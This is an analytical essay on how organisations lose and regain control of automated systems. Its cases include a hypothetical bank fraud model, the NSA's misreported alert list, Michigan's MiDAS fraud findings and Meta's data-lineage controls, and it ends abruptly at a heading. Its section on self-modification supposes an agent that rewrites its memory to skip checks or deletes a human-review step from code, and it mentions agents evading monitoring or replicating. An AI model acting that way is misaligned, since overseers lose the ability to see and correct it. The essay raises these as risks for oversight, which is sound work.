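# How organisations lose control of automated data mining and self-modifying software, and how they keep it

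## What it means for managers to control an automated system

Managers control an automated system when they can tell what it does, set its purpose and limits, notice when it departs from them, and correct or stop it in time. Writers on computing have warned since at least 1960 that organisations could lose this control. The worry now extends to banks that screen payments, agencies that search personal records, and companies whose AI systems edit their own instructions or code. *Managing New Technology* (Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata, 2022), a review of how firms handle the risks of algorithms, describes how larger datasets and better models give an organisation more control over its surroundings, while the complexity of the models makes it harder to understand them and to hold anyone accountable for them.

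Data mining is automated search through large stores of records for patterns or matches. A supermarket does it when it searches a year of loyalty-card purchases for goods that people tend to buy together. A monitoring system checks activity as it happens and raises an alert when something triggers a rule or scores too high on a statistical model. Banks use one to text cardholders and ask them to confirm a purchase abroad. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. An agent arranging a business trip looks up trains, compares the fares with the company's travel policy, books a seat and enters the journey in a calendar. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, count a program as an agent only if it repeats a loop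 of planning a step, acting and observing the result.

### Four abilities in one bank

An imaginary bank handles two million card payments a day. Its data-mining team used past payments, which staff had marked as legitimate or fraudulent, to build a model that scores every new payment. A monitoring system blocks the highest-scoring 0.05 per cent, or 1,000 payments a day, and analysts review these and release the legitimate ones.

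The managers can lose the ability to know what the system does while everything else works. Fraud losses fall, the managers chose the target themselves, they follow the complaints, and a tested switch turns the blocking off, yet nobody can say which features of a payment raise its score. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical study, describes a similar case involving a loan program. The staff could find out whether the program responds to interest rates, for example, only by going through thousands of its recommendations, and they would then have tested only the one pattern they happened to think of. Training determines which results earn a good mark but leaves open which features the program uses to get them, so the bank can know what it trained the program to do without knowing those features. A fraud model may rely on a recent change of address, for instance, and so flag people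 partly because they have just moved house.

Managers can also lose only the ability to set the system's purpose and limits. Suppose the bank rents its model from a supplier that has fixed the model's target as the lowest possible fraud losses and gives no weight to the honest customers whose payments it blocks. The managers understand this, see the effects every week and could cancel the service tomorrow, but they cannot change the target.

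Managers can also lose control because they don't notice that anything has changed. At launch, 300 of the 1,000 payments blocked each day were fraudulent. A year later, fraudsters have changed their methods and only 100 are, so 900 honest customers a day have their cards refused. Engineers use the term "drift" for this kind of gradual change away from what an organisation tested and approved. Analysts release the honest payments one by one, but nobody counts the releases. The managers' chart shows the number of blocked payments, which is fixed at 1,000 a day whatever the model does. The managers know how the scoring works and could restore last year's version within an hour, but they see no reason to.

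Suppose the model starts blocking every payment to one chain of petrol stations on a Friday evening. Within minutes, the managers see the problem and know that a change in the chain's payment codes caused it. But years ago the bank built its payment system so that no payment clears without a score from the model. The managers also can't do a rollback, which means returning to a version the bank approved earlier, because nobody kept one. They can either keep the model running and leave the petrol stations' customers stranded, or switch it off and halt two million payments a day.

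The four abilities depend on one another. Nobody can notice a departure without some idea of what the system should be doing, and a switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it. It is still useful to distinguish the abilities because a failure in each needs a different fix. A better chart, for example, would not have helped the petrol stations. Reid and colleagues use different categories: attribution (working out who or what caused an outcome), authorisation, oversight and evaluation. Their "oversight" covers both seeing what agents do and intervening, but on the Friday evening one was present without the other.

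### Errors, policies and catastrophes

Most of what goes wrong with automated systems is not loss of control. If a bank's model blocks a pensioner's payment for a new fridge and an analyst releases it ten minutes later, the bank has corrected an ordinary error. A system that works on probabilities will make such errors every day, as its managers know. An error becomes part of a loss of control when managers have no way to learn about it or cannot correct it in time. Managers can also lack control when the results are good, because a loan program may recommend only good loans without the bank knowing what the program is doing.

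Managers can have control of a system and still choose a harmful policy. They might discover that their model blocks recent immigrants three times as often as other customers, work out what a repair would cost, and leave the model running. The harm may be worse than that of any malfunction, but the managers have all four abilities and are using them. A regulator or a court might help the customers, but better logs will not. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, raised a similar objection in 1976. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that people ought not to give computers judicial or psychiatric decisions even where the computers might decide correctly. That objection would stand even if the courts controlled their computers perfectly. Cases where managers deliberately avoid finding out about a harm are harder to classify. These managers do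 lack knowledge, but because they chose to, it seems fairer to treat the result as a policy.

In AI safety research, "loss of control" usually means that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody anywhere can bring them back under control. Managers can lose control of a system that others can still stop. If a bank's fraud department cannot stop its model, the bank's engineers can still cut the power, and a regulator can order them to. Reid and colleagues connect the two kinds of failure. Many of the failures they examine resemble, at the level of a whole system, the malfunctions that safety researchers worry about, including agents that evade monitoring, replicate or capture shared infrastructure. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that failures by agents carry distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. These connections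 are a reason to take local failures seriously, but they do not mean that a drifting fraud model is an early stage of the larger kind.

### Three levels of self-modification

All four abilities are harder to keep once the running system differs from the one managers approved. Self-modifying software is software whose later behaviour depends on changes it made itself, and some of these changes go deeper than others.

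Retraining a model on new data is at most a shallow form of self-modification. It changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it, but not the program around it. In the bank, every analyst's verdict on a blocked payment becomes an example for the next version, so the payments the model blocks partly determine what it learns from. This is self-modification if the software retrains the model every night and puts the result straight into use. If staff choose the data and approve each version, the bank is modifying the model.

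An agent can change its behaviour without any change to its model, by rewriting the memory, instructions or tools that it will use next time. Suppose the bank uses an agent to handle the blocked payments, and the agent saves a note to its memory saying that payments to a certain travel company are always honest and need no check. The agent reads the note at the start of every later case. The note has changed the bank's fraud policy, but a log of model versions would not record the change.

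At the deepest level, software rewrites its own code, and researchers have built experimental agents that do so. An agent with permission to edit the fraud program might speed up the scoring and, in the same edit, delete the step that refers large payments to a person. The software can therefore change the limit that managers set on it. The levels overlap somewhat. A tool is code, so an agent that writes itself a new one falls somewhere between editing its tools and editing its program.

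### Wiener on time

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may understand a machine too late to control it. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He rejected the belief that nothing comes out of a machine which people have not put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. He accepted that people may well be able, in principle, to understand any machine's behaviour sooner or later. But understanding it may take longer than the machine takes to do its task, and then criticism has no effect "until long after it is relevant".

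He added that people need both the power to change a machine's course and the information to judge when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a neurological disorder in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. The bank with the unchanging chart similarly lacked the information it needed to judge when to intervene. On the Friday evening, its problem was closer to an inability to intervene.

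Wiener's business example is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example is an odd illustration of speed, because bottles pile up slowly enough that an owner who visited his warehouse once a month would have noticed in time. The loss comes from giving the program a purpose that left out sales, and from the owner finding out late. Wiener himself makes the link to purpose when he writes that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that they gave it the purpose they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

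Wiener's evidence from learning machines is weaker than it looks. The checkers programs of his day modified themselves only in a very shallow way, by reviewing past games and adjusting the weights they gave to factors. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that their maker no longer had completely effective control of them. But the programmer had lost only the ability to predict their moves. He had chosen the factors and the goal of winning, could see who won, and could switch the machine off.

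The argument about time still holds, assuming that the machine's effects spread faster than the people watching it can respond and that those effects are hard to undo. A wrongly blocked payment does little damage if an analyst releases it within ten minutes, however fast the block was. Wiener also says little about checks that run at machine speed. The bank could install a cap that suspends the model once it blocks more than 50 payments to one merchant in an hour. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend moving towards guardrails built into operations, because failures among agents can spread faster than a person can intervene. But the cap protects the bank only against failures that its staff foresaw. Wiener's difficulty remains for other failures, where the harm grows with every minute before someone acts.

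### Weizenbaum on size

Twelve years later Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, quoted Wiener and declared that the situation Wiener had foretold had arrived. He gave a different cause, which had little to do with speed. Teams of programmers build a gigantic system over many years, stringing techniques together until it works. By the time the organisation puts it to use, most of them have left or moved on to other work, and no single person or small team understands its inner workings. According to Weizenbaum, the organisation then makes decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly. It also cannot change those rules, because any substantial alteration to a system that nobody understands is likely to break it. His examples were the target-selection systems of the Vietnam war, the Pentagon's war games and the operating systems of certain large computers, which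 nobody could get rid of even though nobody liked them.

Weizenbaum (1976) took the argument further in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Its chapter *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* describes how such programs come about. A programmer who builds without a plan repairs each fault so that the visible trouble disappears. Because he has no theory of the whole, he can discover only by experiment how one part affects another. The computing centre ends up relying on undocumented programs that only their maker understands, if anyone does. Nicholas Carr, writing on Edge, highlighted the book's account of how a computer can become so enmeshed in the structure around it that the organisation can no longer remove it. A program could reach this state just as easily whether it runs once a month or a thousand times a second.

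Weizenbaum did not think that size alone made a program incomprehensible. He contrasted the patchworks with Dendral and Mathlab, programs for chemistry and mathematics that rested on explicit theories. Bugs aside, a user who disputed an answer from Mathlab was disputing mathematics that anyone could look up. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, quotes his 1979 remark that even huge systems need not be incomprehensible if they model robust theories. So he assumes that the programs organisations depend on have no such theory behind them. He also assumes that a few people must hold the understanding of a program themselves, and that the organisation cannot stop using it. He gives examples to support his claim that nobody can safely change these systems, but no count of how often attempts succeed or fail.

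Rosenberg loosens the second of these assumptions. The thesis argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Airline clerks may fully understand a reservation system they use every day, while the analysts who try to modify it do not. Likewise, the fraud managers need to know what their system responds to, how often it is wrong and how to restore an earlier version, but they do not need to read every line of code. Good tests and saved versions can supply much of that knowledge long after the original programmers have left. Trained models make the lack of a theory worse, because the bank may have documented thoroughly how it trained its model and still not know why a given payment scored high. Weizenbaum had recognised both problems by 1962, when he joked in *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* that the programs with the highest IQs are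 obviously those whose author has lost track of them, either because they learn or because he documented them badly. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) reprints the joke.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) discusses the thesis that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system. Organisations can lose control long before they reach that limit, because news reaches managers late, staff leave or a backup is missing.

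### Where control gives way

An organisation like the bank can lose control at eight points. Managers may give themselves, a court or a regulator a false description of a system, and then set limits that do not fit the real one. Data may arrive from a source that nobody recorded, or go on to uses that nobody approved. Models may drift as the organisation retrains them. A self-modifying agent may alter its own instructions, tools or code after managers have approved it. Review fails when such changes come in faster than people can read them. Many organisations also lack a complete register of their automated processes, with a named owner who answers for each. Keeping a register takes more work as the number of models grows, and Toye Scott and colleagues cite a 2017 McKinsey estimate that the number at large financial institutions was rising by as much as 10 to 25 per cent a year. Warnings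 get lost when the analyst who sees a problem has no route to a manager with the authority to act. Finally, managers may be unable to stop a system because the mechanism for doing so is missing or untested, or because the organisation can no longer work without the system.

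## Data-mining programmes that their own managers could not describe

For more than two years the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave a court a false account of one of its data-mining programmes. Nobody at the agency seems to have meant to deceive the court. Some staff knew how the programme worked, but others wrote the reports, and no review caught the mistake until January 2009.

### What the court allowed

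The programme collected records of telephone calls in bulk. Each record held the numbers at both ends of a call and its date, time and length, but not names or what the callers said. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of US court cases, the programme began on executive authority alone after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests for intelligence surveillance without an opposing side, first approved it on 24 May 2006.

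Nearly all the calls involved people whom nobody was investigating. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2 March 2009), the judge explained that this would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse the government's request. The court had agreed because the government had sworn that the records were vital to finding terrorists and had proposed strict limits on their use. Under the most important limit, the NSA could search the archived records from a number only if specific facts gave rise to a "reasonable articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to one of the terrorist groups the court had listed.

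The choice of starting number, or seed, mattered because analysts' searches spread three steps out from it. Software found every number that had been in contact with the seed, then every number in contact with those, and then every number in contact with that second group. If each number had been in contact with 40 new ones, a single seed would lead to more than 65,000 numbers.

### How the alert list worked

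The NSA had built an "alert list" to help analysts decide which calls to look at first. The list predated the court's first order, and the NSA rebuilt it in May 2006. Telephone companies delivered new records every day, and software compared the numbers in them with the numbers on the list. The software raised an alert when, for example, a foreign number on the list had been in contact with any number in the United States. If staff had already approved the listed number under the court's standard, the software could trace its contacts through the archive. Otherwise, an analyst received the alert and had to judge that the number met the standard before anyone could use it as a seed.

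The court required the NSA to have grounds for suspicion about a number before searching the records for it, but the NSA was searching the records first to decide which numbers to assess for suspicion.

Most of the comparisons therefore broke the rule. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, and staff had approved only 1,935 of them, or 11 per cent. The other 15,900 included numbers that nobody had assessed and some that staff had rejected. The figures come from a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, which accompanied the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009).

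The agency had told the court something quite different. In its first report, on 18 August 2006, it described a list of 3,980 numbers and said that staff added a foreign number only after finding that it met the standard. It also said that every domestic number either had the court's own approval or had been in direct contact with an approved foreign number. The government repeated this account in similar words in every later report up to December 2008.

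The NSA also misreported the length of the alert list. It had instead been counting the approved phone numbers in a separate table, which held every number that staff had ever assessed. In December 2008 it told the court that the list had 27,090 entries, about 9,000 more than Alexander gave for January 2009.

### A draft that nobody corrected

On 25 May 2006, the day after the court's first order, technical staff asked the agency's lawyers to approve their procedures for handling the records. The procedures did not state outright that the list mixed approved and unapproved numbers, although a close reading would have shown it. A lawyer approved them the same day and added a reminder that nobody could search the archive without meeting the court's standard.

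In August another lawyer drafted the first report to the court, but he misunderstood how the list worked. He emailed the draft to colleagues on a Saturday and asked them to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". In a later review of the whole system, the NSA (2009) found that his description of how the list worked matched a similar process in another programme, which the agency had set up differently.

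The main technical reviewer left the description unchanged, although it omitted the unapproved part of the list. It came from the lawyers, who had already approved the procedures, and the reviewer took it to be legally correct because nobody could trace contacts through the archive from an unapproved number. The lawyer relied on the technical staff for the facts, the reviewer relied on the lawyer for the law, and neither established whether the description was true of the software. Alexander concluded that the people who reviewed the report had never fully understood what the others meant by its terms.

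Alexander also told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system, and that this had probably contributed to the error. The case partly fits Weizenbaum's 1972 warning about systems that nobody understands as a whole, but the alert list was not an obscure part of the system. Alexander listed eleven people who knew, or may have known, that it contained unapproved numbers. The agency had sent its inaccurate reports to five of them, though he cautioned that these five may not have read them. Someone who knew the list could have caught the mistake by reading a few paragraphs carefully, without understanding the whole architecture.

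### Overseers who relied on the same account

The NSA's inspector general came close to preventing the error in April 2006, when his office suggested that the court's order spell out the alert process, but the agency did not adopt the suggestion. When the office examined the programme's controls later that year, it focused on searches of the archive, because technical staff had indicated in internal correspondence that the numbers on the list were approved. In September it judged the controls "adequate" and in several respects stricter than the court required.

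Department of Justice lawyers attended at least eight oversight sessions on the programme before 2009, and the NSA has no record of anyone raising the unapproved numbers there. At a hearing in August 2006, however, the judge asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the first report was accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge, and the witness did.

An overseer who relies on the operator's description inherits the operator's mistakes and idea of where the risks lie. The inspector general's staff examined searches of the archive thoroughly because, on the account they had, the list posed no problem. Sworn testimony could not expose an error that the witness presumably shared. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court acknowledged that, with collection on this scale, it had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor the programme. The passage the court received at each renewal always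 went back to one lawyer's draft, so its repetition was not independent confirmation, though it may have looked like it.

Department of Justice lawyers discovered the mistake at a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009. They asked how the alert process worked and noticed that the answer, from a member of the technical directorate, did not match the reports. The NSA confirmed most of their understanding by email on 14 January, and the department notified the court the next day.

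A much cruder check would also have worked. In January 2009, anyone who picked two numbers at random from the alert list and looked them up in the table of approvals would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that nobody had approved. A court can ask for a check like this, or for a count of the entries, without understanding the software.

### The argument over "archived" data

The NSA explained the list by noting that the court's orders restricted access to "archived" data. Alexander wrote that, inside the agency, the term normally referred to records in the databases that analysts search, not to data at earlier stages of processing. The alert software compared numbers with incoming records, so by the NSA's account the staff who designed it believed that the restriction did not yet apply. They plausibly did believe this, since the word appears in the orders and the lawyer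 who approved the procedures in May 2006 had stressed access to the archive.

The court answered that this reading "strains credulity" and that it was hard to imagine why a central protection should depend on whether a record had reached a particular database. The NSA decided where and when to store the records, so it could have avoided the rule by searching them before adding them to that database.

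The NSA had also argued that its lawyers' approval was unsurprising, because it handled other intelligence similarly. The court replied that, if so, the problem came from the agency's decision to treat these records like material collected under other powers, to which the court's limits did not apply, and not from a misunderstood word. By August the government had largely accepted this point, conceding in the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) that the agency had in several instances handled the records as it handled other collections, without the necessary regard for their special rules.

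No meaning of the word could excuse the false reports. If staff believed that the orders allowed unapproved numbers on the list, the agency could have told the court in August 2006, and the court could have corrected the mistake. Alexander accepted that the inaccurate description had denied the court this chance.

The known consequences for individuals were limited. The NSA reviewed the 275 reports it had issued from the programme and found that none had started from an unapproved seed. The alerts went only to NSA counterterrorism staff, although from January 2008 they could see the US numbers that the software had previously masked.

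### Repairs that did not hold

Apart from the alert list, NSA analysts also searched the records from unapproved numbers. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts used 2,373 foreign numbers to search the records without first establishing that the numbers met the standard. They did not know they were searching these records. The agency had trained its newly authorised analysts in the court's rules, but the training was of little use when analysts could not tell that the rules applied.

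The NSA suspended the 31 analysts' access until they had more training. It also changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to the records and acknowledge that they were doing so. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched from five unapproved numbers. Two analysts made another 280 improper queries between December 2008 and January 2009, when the change was fully in place.

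The NSA's repair of the alert list also went wrong. On 16 January 2009 the agency set the software to delete any alert that came from an unapproved number, and it began to build a new list of approved numbers only. A few days later it loaded the wrong list, which held about 27,000 numbers marked as approved. Some 600 of these were US numbers that had not had the court-required review by the agency's lawyers, and 46 of them set off alerts. Managers were able to shut the whole process down easily on 24 January, but they could not be sure what the list would do while it was running.

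On 17 February the government told the court that no further action was needed. The next day NSA staff found that another tool had been using unapproved numbers to search the records since May 2006. The tool showed analysts how many contacts and calls a number had, and it combined these records with intelligence from other sources without distinguishing the two.

In its order of 2 March, the court concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty that the agency was complying. It refused to accept new software as proof that a problem was solved. It also noted that, in a separate matter, a filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked since the NSA activated a site in July 2008, and that the agency had discovered this only in January 2009.

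The court let the NSA keep collecting records but barred analysts from searching them unless the court gave permission case by case or there was an imminent threat to life. The court would consider restoring normal access only after the government reported on a review of the entire system and swore that it had tested its technical repairs and shown that they worked.

### Checking the description against the system

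In January, Alexander had ordered an end-to-end review, which follows data from the point where it enters a system to its last use and checks each step against the rules. The NSA assembled a team of engineers, lawyers and intelligence staff, who extracted 93 requirements from the court's order and the government's application and declaration. They then diagrammed the path the records took. Such a diagram is a record of data lineage, meaning where data came from, how it changed and which systems used it. Finally, they compared eight main components, made up of 248 smaller ones, with the requirements.

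The NSA's review, completed on 25 June 2009, identified nine new areas of concern. The agency's oversight office had not known that one database of call records existed, so it had never audited the searches there. When it later audited samples of those searches, it found none that were improper. Engineers in the counterterrorism organisation had built seven of the 19 analytic tools wholly or partly themselves, with limited control over versions and changes. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could open a database of search results. This arrangement was older than the court's first order, and nobody had changed it to comply with that order. In the summer of 2008 the agency had disabled the analysts' link to the database, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in until June 2009.

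One finding was that the NSA's practice did not match the court's earlier orders, which required technical staff to process the records on selected machines over encrypted connections. The NSA had no specially designated machines and did not encrypt traffic on its internal classified networks. It believed that guards, locks and passwords gave the necessary protection, and perhaps they did, but the court had approved other arrangements.

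The review found so much because the team had two independent sources, the text of the rules and the running system. Comparing successive quarterly reports can reveal only inconsistencies between them, and the NSA's reports had been consistently wrong. The agency attributed the problems to a "lack of shared understanding" among its operational, technical, legal and oversight staff, rather than to a single cause. The history of the August 2006 draft supports this diagnosis, although the agency had an obvious interest in one that blamed nobody in particular.

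The NSA also made two technical changes in February 2009 that depended less on anyone describing the system correctly. It withdrew the digital certificates that let automated tools into its main database of call contacts, which cut off every such tool, including any that managers had forgotten. It also installed a barrier that checked the seed of each search against the table of approvals and blocked the search if the seed was unapproved. The barrier did not cover the database that the oversight office had overlooked, and it hindered technicians who had good reason to run test searches from unapproved numbers.

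Even a thorough review can miss things. In August the government reported that a feature in a search tool had been giving analysts information from a fourth step of contacts, when the court allowed only three. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that in September the NSA told the court about several more instances of mishandled data. The review had also taken more than five months, and the NSA had conducted it itself, so the court still depended on the agency for its information, which now included test results as well as descriptions. According to the Department of Justice, the NSA also created a full-time director of compliance position, and any new automated search process would need approval from both the department and the court. Without such a rule, later changes to a system may make an accurate description of it false.

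### Fraud findings without staff review in Michigan

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued automatic fraud decisions using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Comparing the software with its specification might have missed the central fault in these decisions. At the NSA, analysts decided what to do about an alert from an unapproved number, but MiDAS could automatically find that a person had committed fraud and set the penalty.

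This was largely by design. According to a summary of the federal appeals court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023), the agency wanted software that would decide as many parts of a claim as possible. The programmers used logic trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests. The software made a finding of fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or ticked certain multiple-choice answers. It was applying its rule as written, but the rule did not establish that anyone had been dishonest, because people also fail to return forms when they have moved house, fallen ill or misunderstood a letter.

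State records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a major fault in loading data into the $47 million system. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information.

The best figures for the scale come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gives roughly 50,000 cases, involving about 40,000 people, between October 2013 and August 2015. The computer decided more than 20,000 of these cases without staff involvement. It identified roughly 28,000 others, in which staff had some involvement. Gilman writes in a Harvard law journal that the system accused over 40,000 people without any human involvement, but the agency's breakdown does not support so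 broad a claim.

Michigan Public (2016) reported that a state review had found an error rate of 93 per cent in findings that the computer had made alone. The rate does not apply to cases in which staff took part. If it held for 20,000 computer-made findings, about 18,600 of them were wrong.

With an error rate that high, a manager who picked 20 of those files at random and had someone investigate them properly could have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes. This would have taken a few days and required no knowledge of the code. A useful check on a system's description therefore has to include its results. For example, managers can test the claim that "the software identifies fraud" only by finding out what the claimants did.

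The agency had also made it harder for claimants to point out false accusations. Federal judge Lawson wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* that the system gave accused people little or no notice and in many instances failed to allow an appeal. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let a due-process claim go forward because the claimants alleged that the state had taken their property without adequate notice or a prior hearing.

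The backlog of appeals nonetheless grew from June 2013, before MiDAS started, to a peak of more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to the state auditor's figures in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The software therefore cannot account for all of it. Managers could not have concluded from the backlog alone that the fraud findings were wrong, but it gave them a reason to check some of the case files.

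In August 2015 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases and gave the decisions to trained staff. The state spent $20 million to settle a class action in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan. Human involvement did not guarantee a sound finding, however. By 2017 the agency was also re-examining the 28,000 cases in which its staff had played some part.

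## Tracing where data goes and what monitoring misses

The NSA's reviewers had to follow only one kind of record through one programme, but most large organisations hold many kinds of data and keep finding new uses for them. Their managers can lose track of where data has gone, or fail to notice that it never arrived where they needed it.

### How data leaves its original purpose

Suppose the imaginary bank asks customers for a mobile number so that it can text them about suspicious payments, and promises not to use the number for advertising. A note attached to the table of numbers records this promise. One team copies the table into a test database without the note. Another team joins the numbers to card purchases, so that each customer has a single row. Analysts then use the country codes in the joined table to guess whether each customer has family abroad. This guess is a derived feature,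 meaning a new value computed from existing data.

The marketing department finds a column named "family abroad" and uses it to advertise money transfers. Nobody there has seen a phone number or heard of the promise. A manager who searched the bank's databases for phone numbers would find the test copy and the joined table, but not the "family abroad" column. To find that column, she would have to ask every team what it had built and from what data, and some of the people who knew would have left.

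Even plain copies of data are hard to track. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, reviewed the world's largest banks in *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). The review describes a bank with many separate data lakes, which are central stores of raw data. Different parts of the group managed them in different ways, and some of the data was duplicated or unused. The bank had to work out which lakes it had before it could decide which to close.

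### The Facebook memo

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's Ad and Business Product team described a similar problem in a memo for the company's leaders, according to Engadget's *Leaked document indicates Facebook has little insight*. The news site Motherboard published the leaked memo in 2022. The engineers wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. Information Age reports that they concluded Facebook could not confidently make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected it to.

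SlashGear's *Facebook Admitted To Lack Of Control Over User Data In Leaked Document* reports that Facebook engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink and the company's systems to a lake. Once the ink is poured in, nobody can control where it flows or get it back. The comparison suits features derived from user data better than copies of it, since an engineer can still search for a copied phone number.

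Facebook replied that it was "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the memo that the company could not comply with privacy regulations, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This does not quite answer the engineers, whose complaint was about control and explanation, because a company may use all its data lawfully and still be unable to show that it does. InsideHook's *Facebook Apparently Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing With Your Personal Data* gives the memo's title as "ABP Privacy Infra, Long Range Investments". That is a reason to read the memo with some caution, since people who want their employer to invest in something have an incentive to stress how badly it is needed.

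Two senior Facebook engineers testified in March 2022 in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A neutral expert known as a special master led the hearing, which concerned 55 of Facebook's subsystems. Vice reports that one of the engineers would have been surprised if any single person could say conclusively where those subsystems stored personal data. *Facebook Engineers* (Biddle, 2022) reports that the special master asked how anyone could find out which systems held data that software had inferred about users, and that the engineer did not know.

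No single person needs to know where everything is if the organisation has written it down. But when the special master at the Facebook hearing insisted that "someone must have a diagram", the engineer began his answer by describing a "somewhat strange" engineering culture, according to The Intercept (2022). The article also quotes testimony that finding what was missing from the files Facebook produces when users ask to download their information would take even more work than producing them had. To find a gap, the company would need some independent idea of what the files should contain.

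### Five tables and a restriction

People inside Facebook knew this problem as "data lineage", according to a Motherboard report cited by FlowingData. Engineers often draw lineage as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a table, a model or a report, and an arrow runs from A to B if some process reads A to produce B. A restriction on a source then covers every point you can reach by following the arrows from it. Following the arrows backwards from a report leads to all the data that went into it.

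The bank might have five tables joined by four arrows. It has promised not to use the security numbers for advertising, but it may use the card purchases.

| Table | Built from | Restricted on the full map | Restricted if the map lacks the arrow from profiles to scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security numbers | Customers' answers | Yes | Yes |
| Card purchases | Payment system | No | No |
| Customer profiles | Security numbers and card purchases | Yes | Yes |
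| Travel scores | Customer profiles | Yes | No |
| Advertising audience | Travel scores | Yes | No |

A customer gets a high travel score for buying airline tickets or having a foreign phone number, and the bank shows travel insurance advertisements to people with high scores. On the full map, the restriction on the security numbers carries over to the profiles, then to the scores and the audience. The bank is breaking its promise, even though the audience table contains no phone numbers. It can fix this by calculating the scores without phone numbers.

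Now suppose an analyst downloads the profiles, calculates the scores in a spreadsheet and uploads the result. The software that draws the map records a download and an upload but cannot connect them. The map loses one of its four arrows, so two of the three tables downstream of the security numbers appear unrestricted. The managers could tell a regulator in good faith that no advertising system depends on the numbers.

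Spreadsheets like this are common in banks. The European Central Bank's *Sound risk data reporting* (2025) describes inspections that covered about a third of the banks the ECB supervises directly. Inspectors found that banks relied too much on weakly controlled manual workarounds, some of which used tools that nobody had documented or connected to the main systems. The imaginary bank could look for missing arrows by comparing its map with the database's log of who has read each table. If the log showed a download with no known destination, it would be worth asking the analyst where the data went.

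The opposite error is over-marking. Suppose the bank now calculates the scores from airline purchases alone. The scores still come from the profiles table, so the arrows are the same and the map still restricts the audience, which blocks a lawful campaign. The bank can avoid this by recording lineage for each column instead of each table, because no arrow then leads from the phone numbers to the scores. But this makes the map much larger, since a profiles table with 200 columns becomes 200 points instead of one.

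Over-marking can also spread. If a team writes the travel scores back into the card purchases table, a map that tracks only whole tables will mark the purchases as restricted too, along with everything the bank builds from them. Staff whose lawful work keeps getting blocked are likely to ask for exceptions, and managers may grant them without much thought.

A column map can miss a real use of data, though, because it traces only the values in each column. Perhaps the profiles table includes only customers who gave a security number. The scores depend on airline purchases alone, yet everyone in the advertising audience is there partly because they gave the bank a number for another purpose. The bank's lawyers might disagree about whether this breaks the promise, but they wouldn't learn of it from the map.

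### What Meta has built since

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since described several attempts to enforce such restrictions automatically. It first used point checks, which test a program's permission when it tries to open a particular data store, and used lineage to work out which stores needed them. Meta (2024) found this workable on a small scale, but engineers still had to audit many individual stores.

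Meta then turned to information-flow control, which it calls Policy Zones. A restriction travels with the data, and the system checks it whenever a program processes or moves the data. In the bank, a program that had read the security numbers would be unable to write its results to a table approved for advertising. The check happens before the data arrives, whereas an audit might find the problem months later. Waye (2025), a Meta privacy engineer, explains in the talk *Policy Zones* that the system covers both the programs that first collect data and the warehouses that process it in bulk.

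Someone still has to find the data that needs a label. Meta (2025) built tools that give its developers lineage data to use when they add privacy controls, and it learned from the project that lineage needed attention early. Waye also lists difficulties that one would expect from the five tables. Engineers have to prevent "label creep", the spread of restrictions to data that does not need them, and keep labels consistent across very different systems. They must also manage reclassification, changing the label on data when, for example, the bank has reduced a table of phone numbers to a count of customers per country. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), another talk by a Meta engineer, reviews early versions of the system under the subtitle "What We Tried That Didn't Work".

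By July 2025 Meta was using Policy Zones widely in its bulk-processing systems, across its family of apps. Meta (2025) cites the size of the deployment as evidence that the tools are easy to use. That seems fair, but a wide deployment could still leave some restricted data unlabelled. All these accounts also come from the company or its employees. An outside auditor could learn more by tracing what happened to a sample of restricted records.

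### Trades that the monitoring system never received

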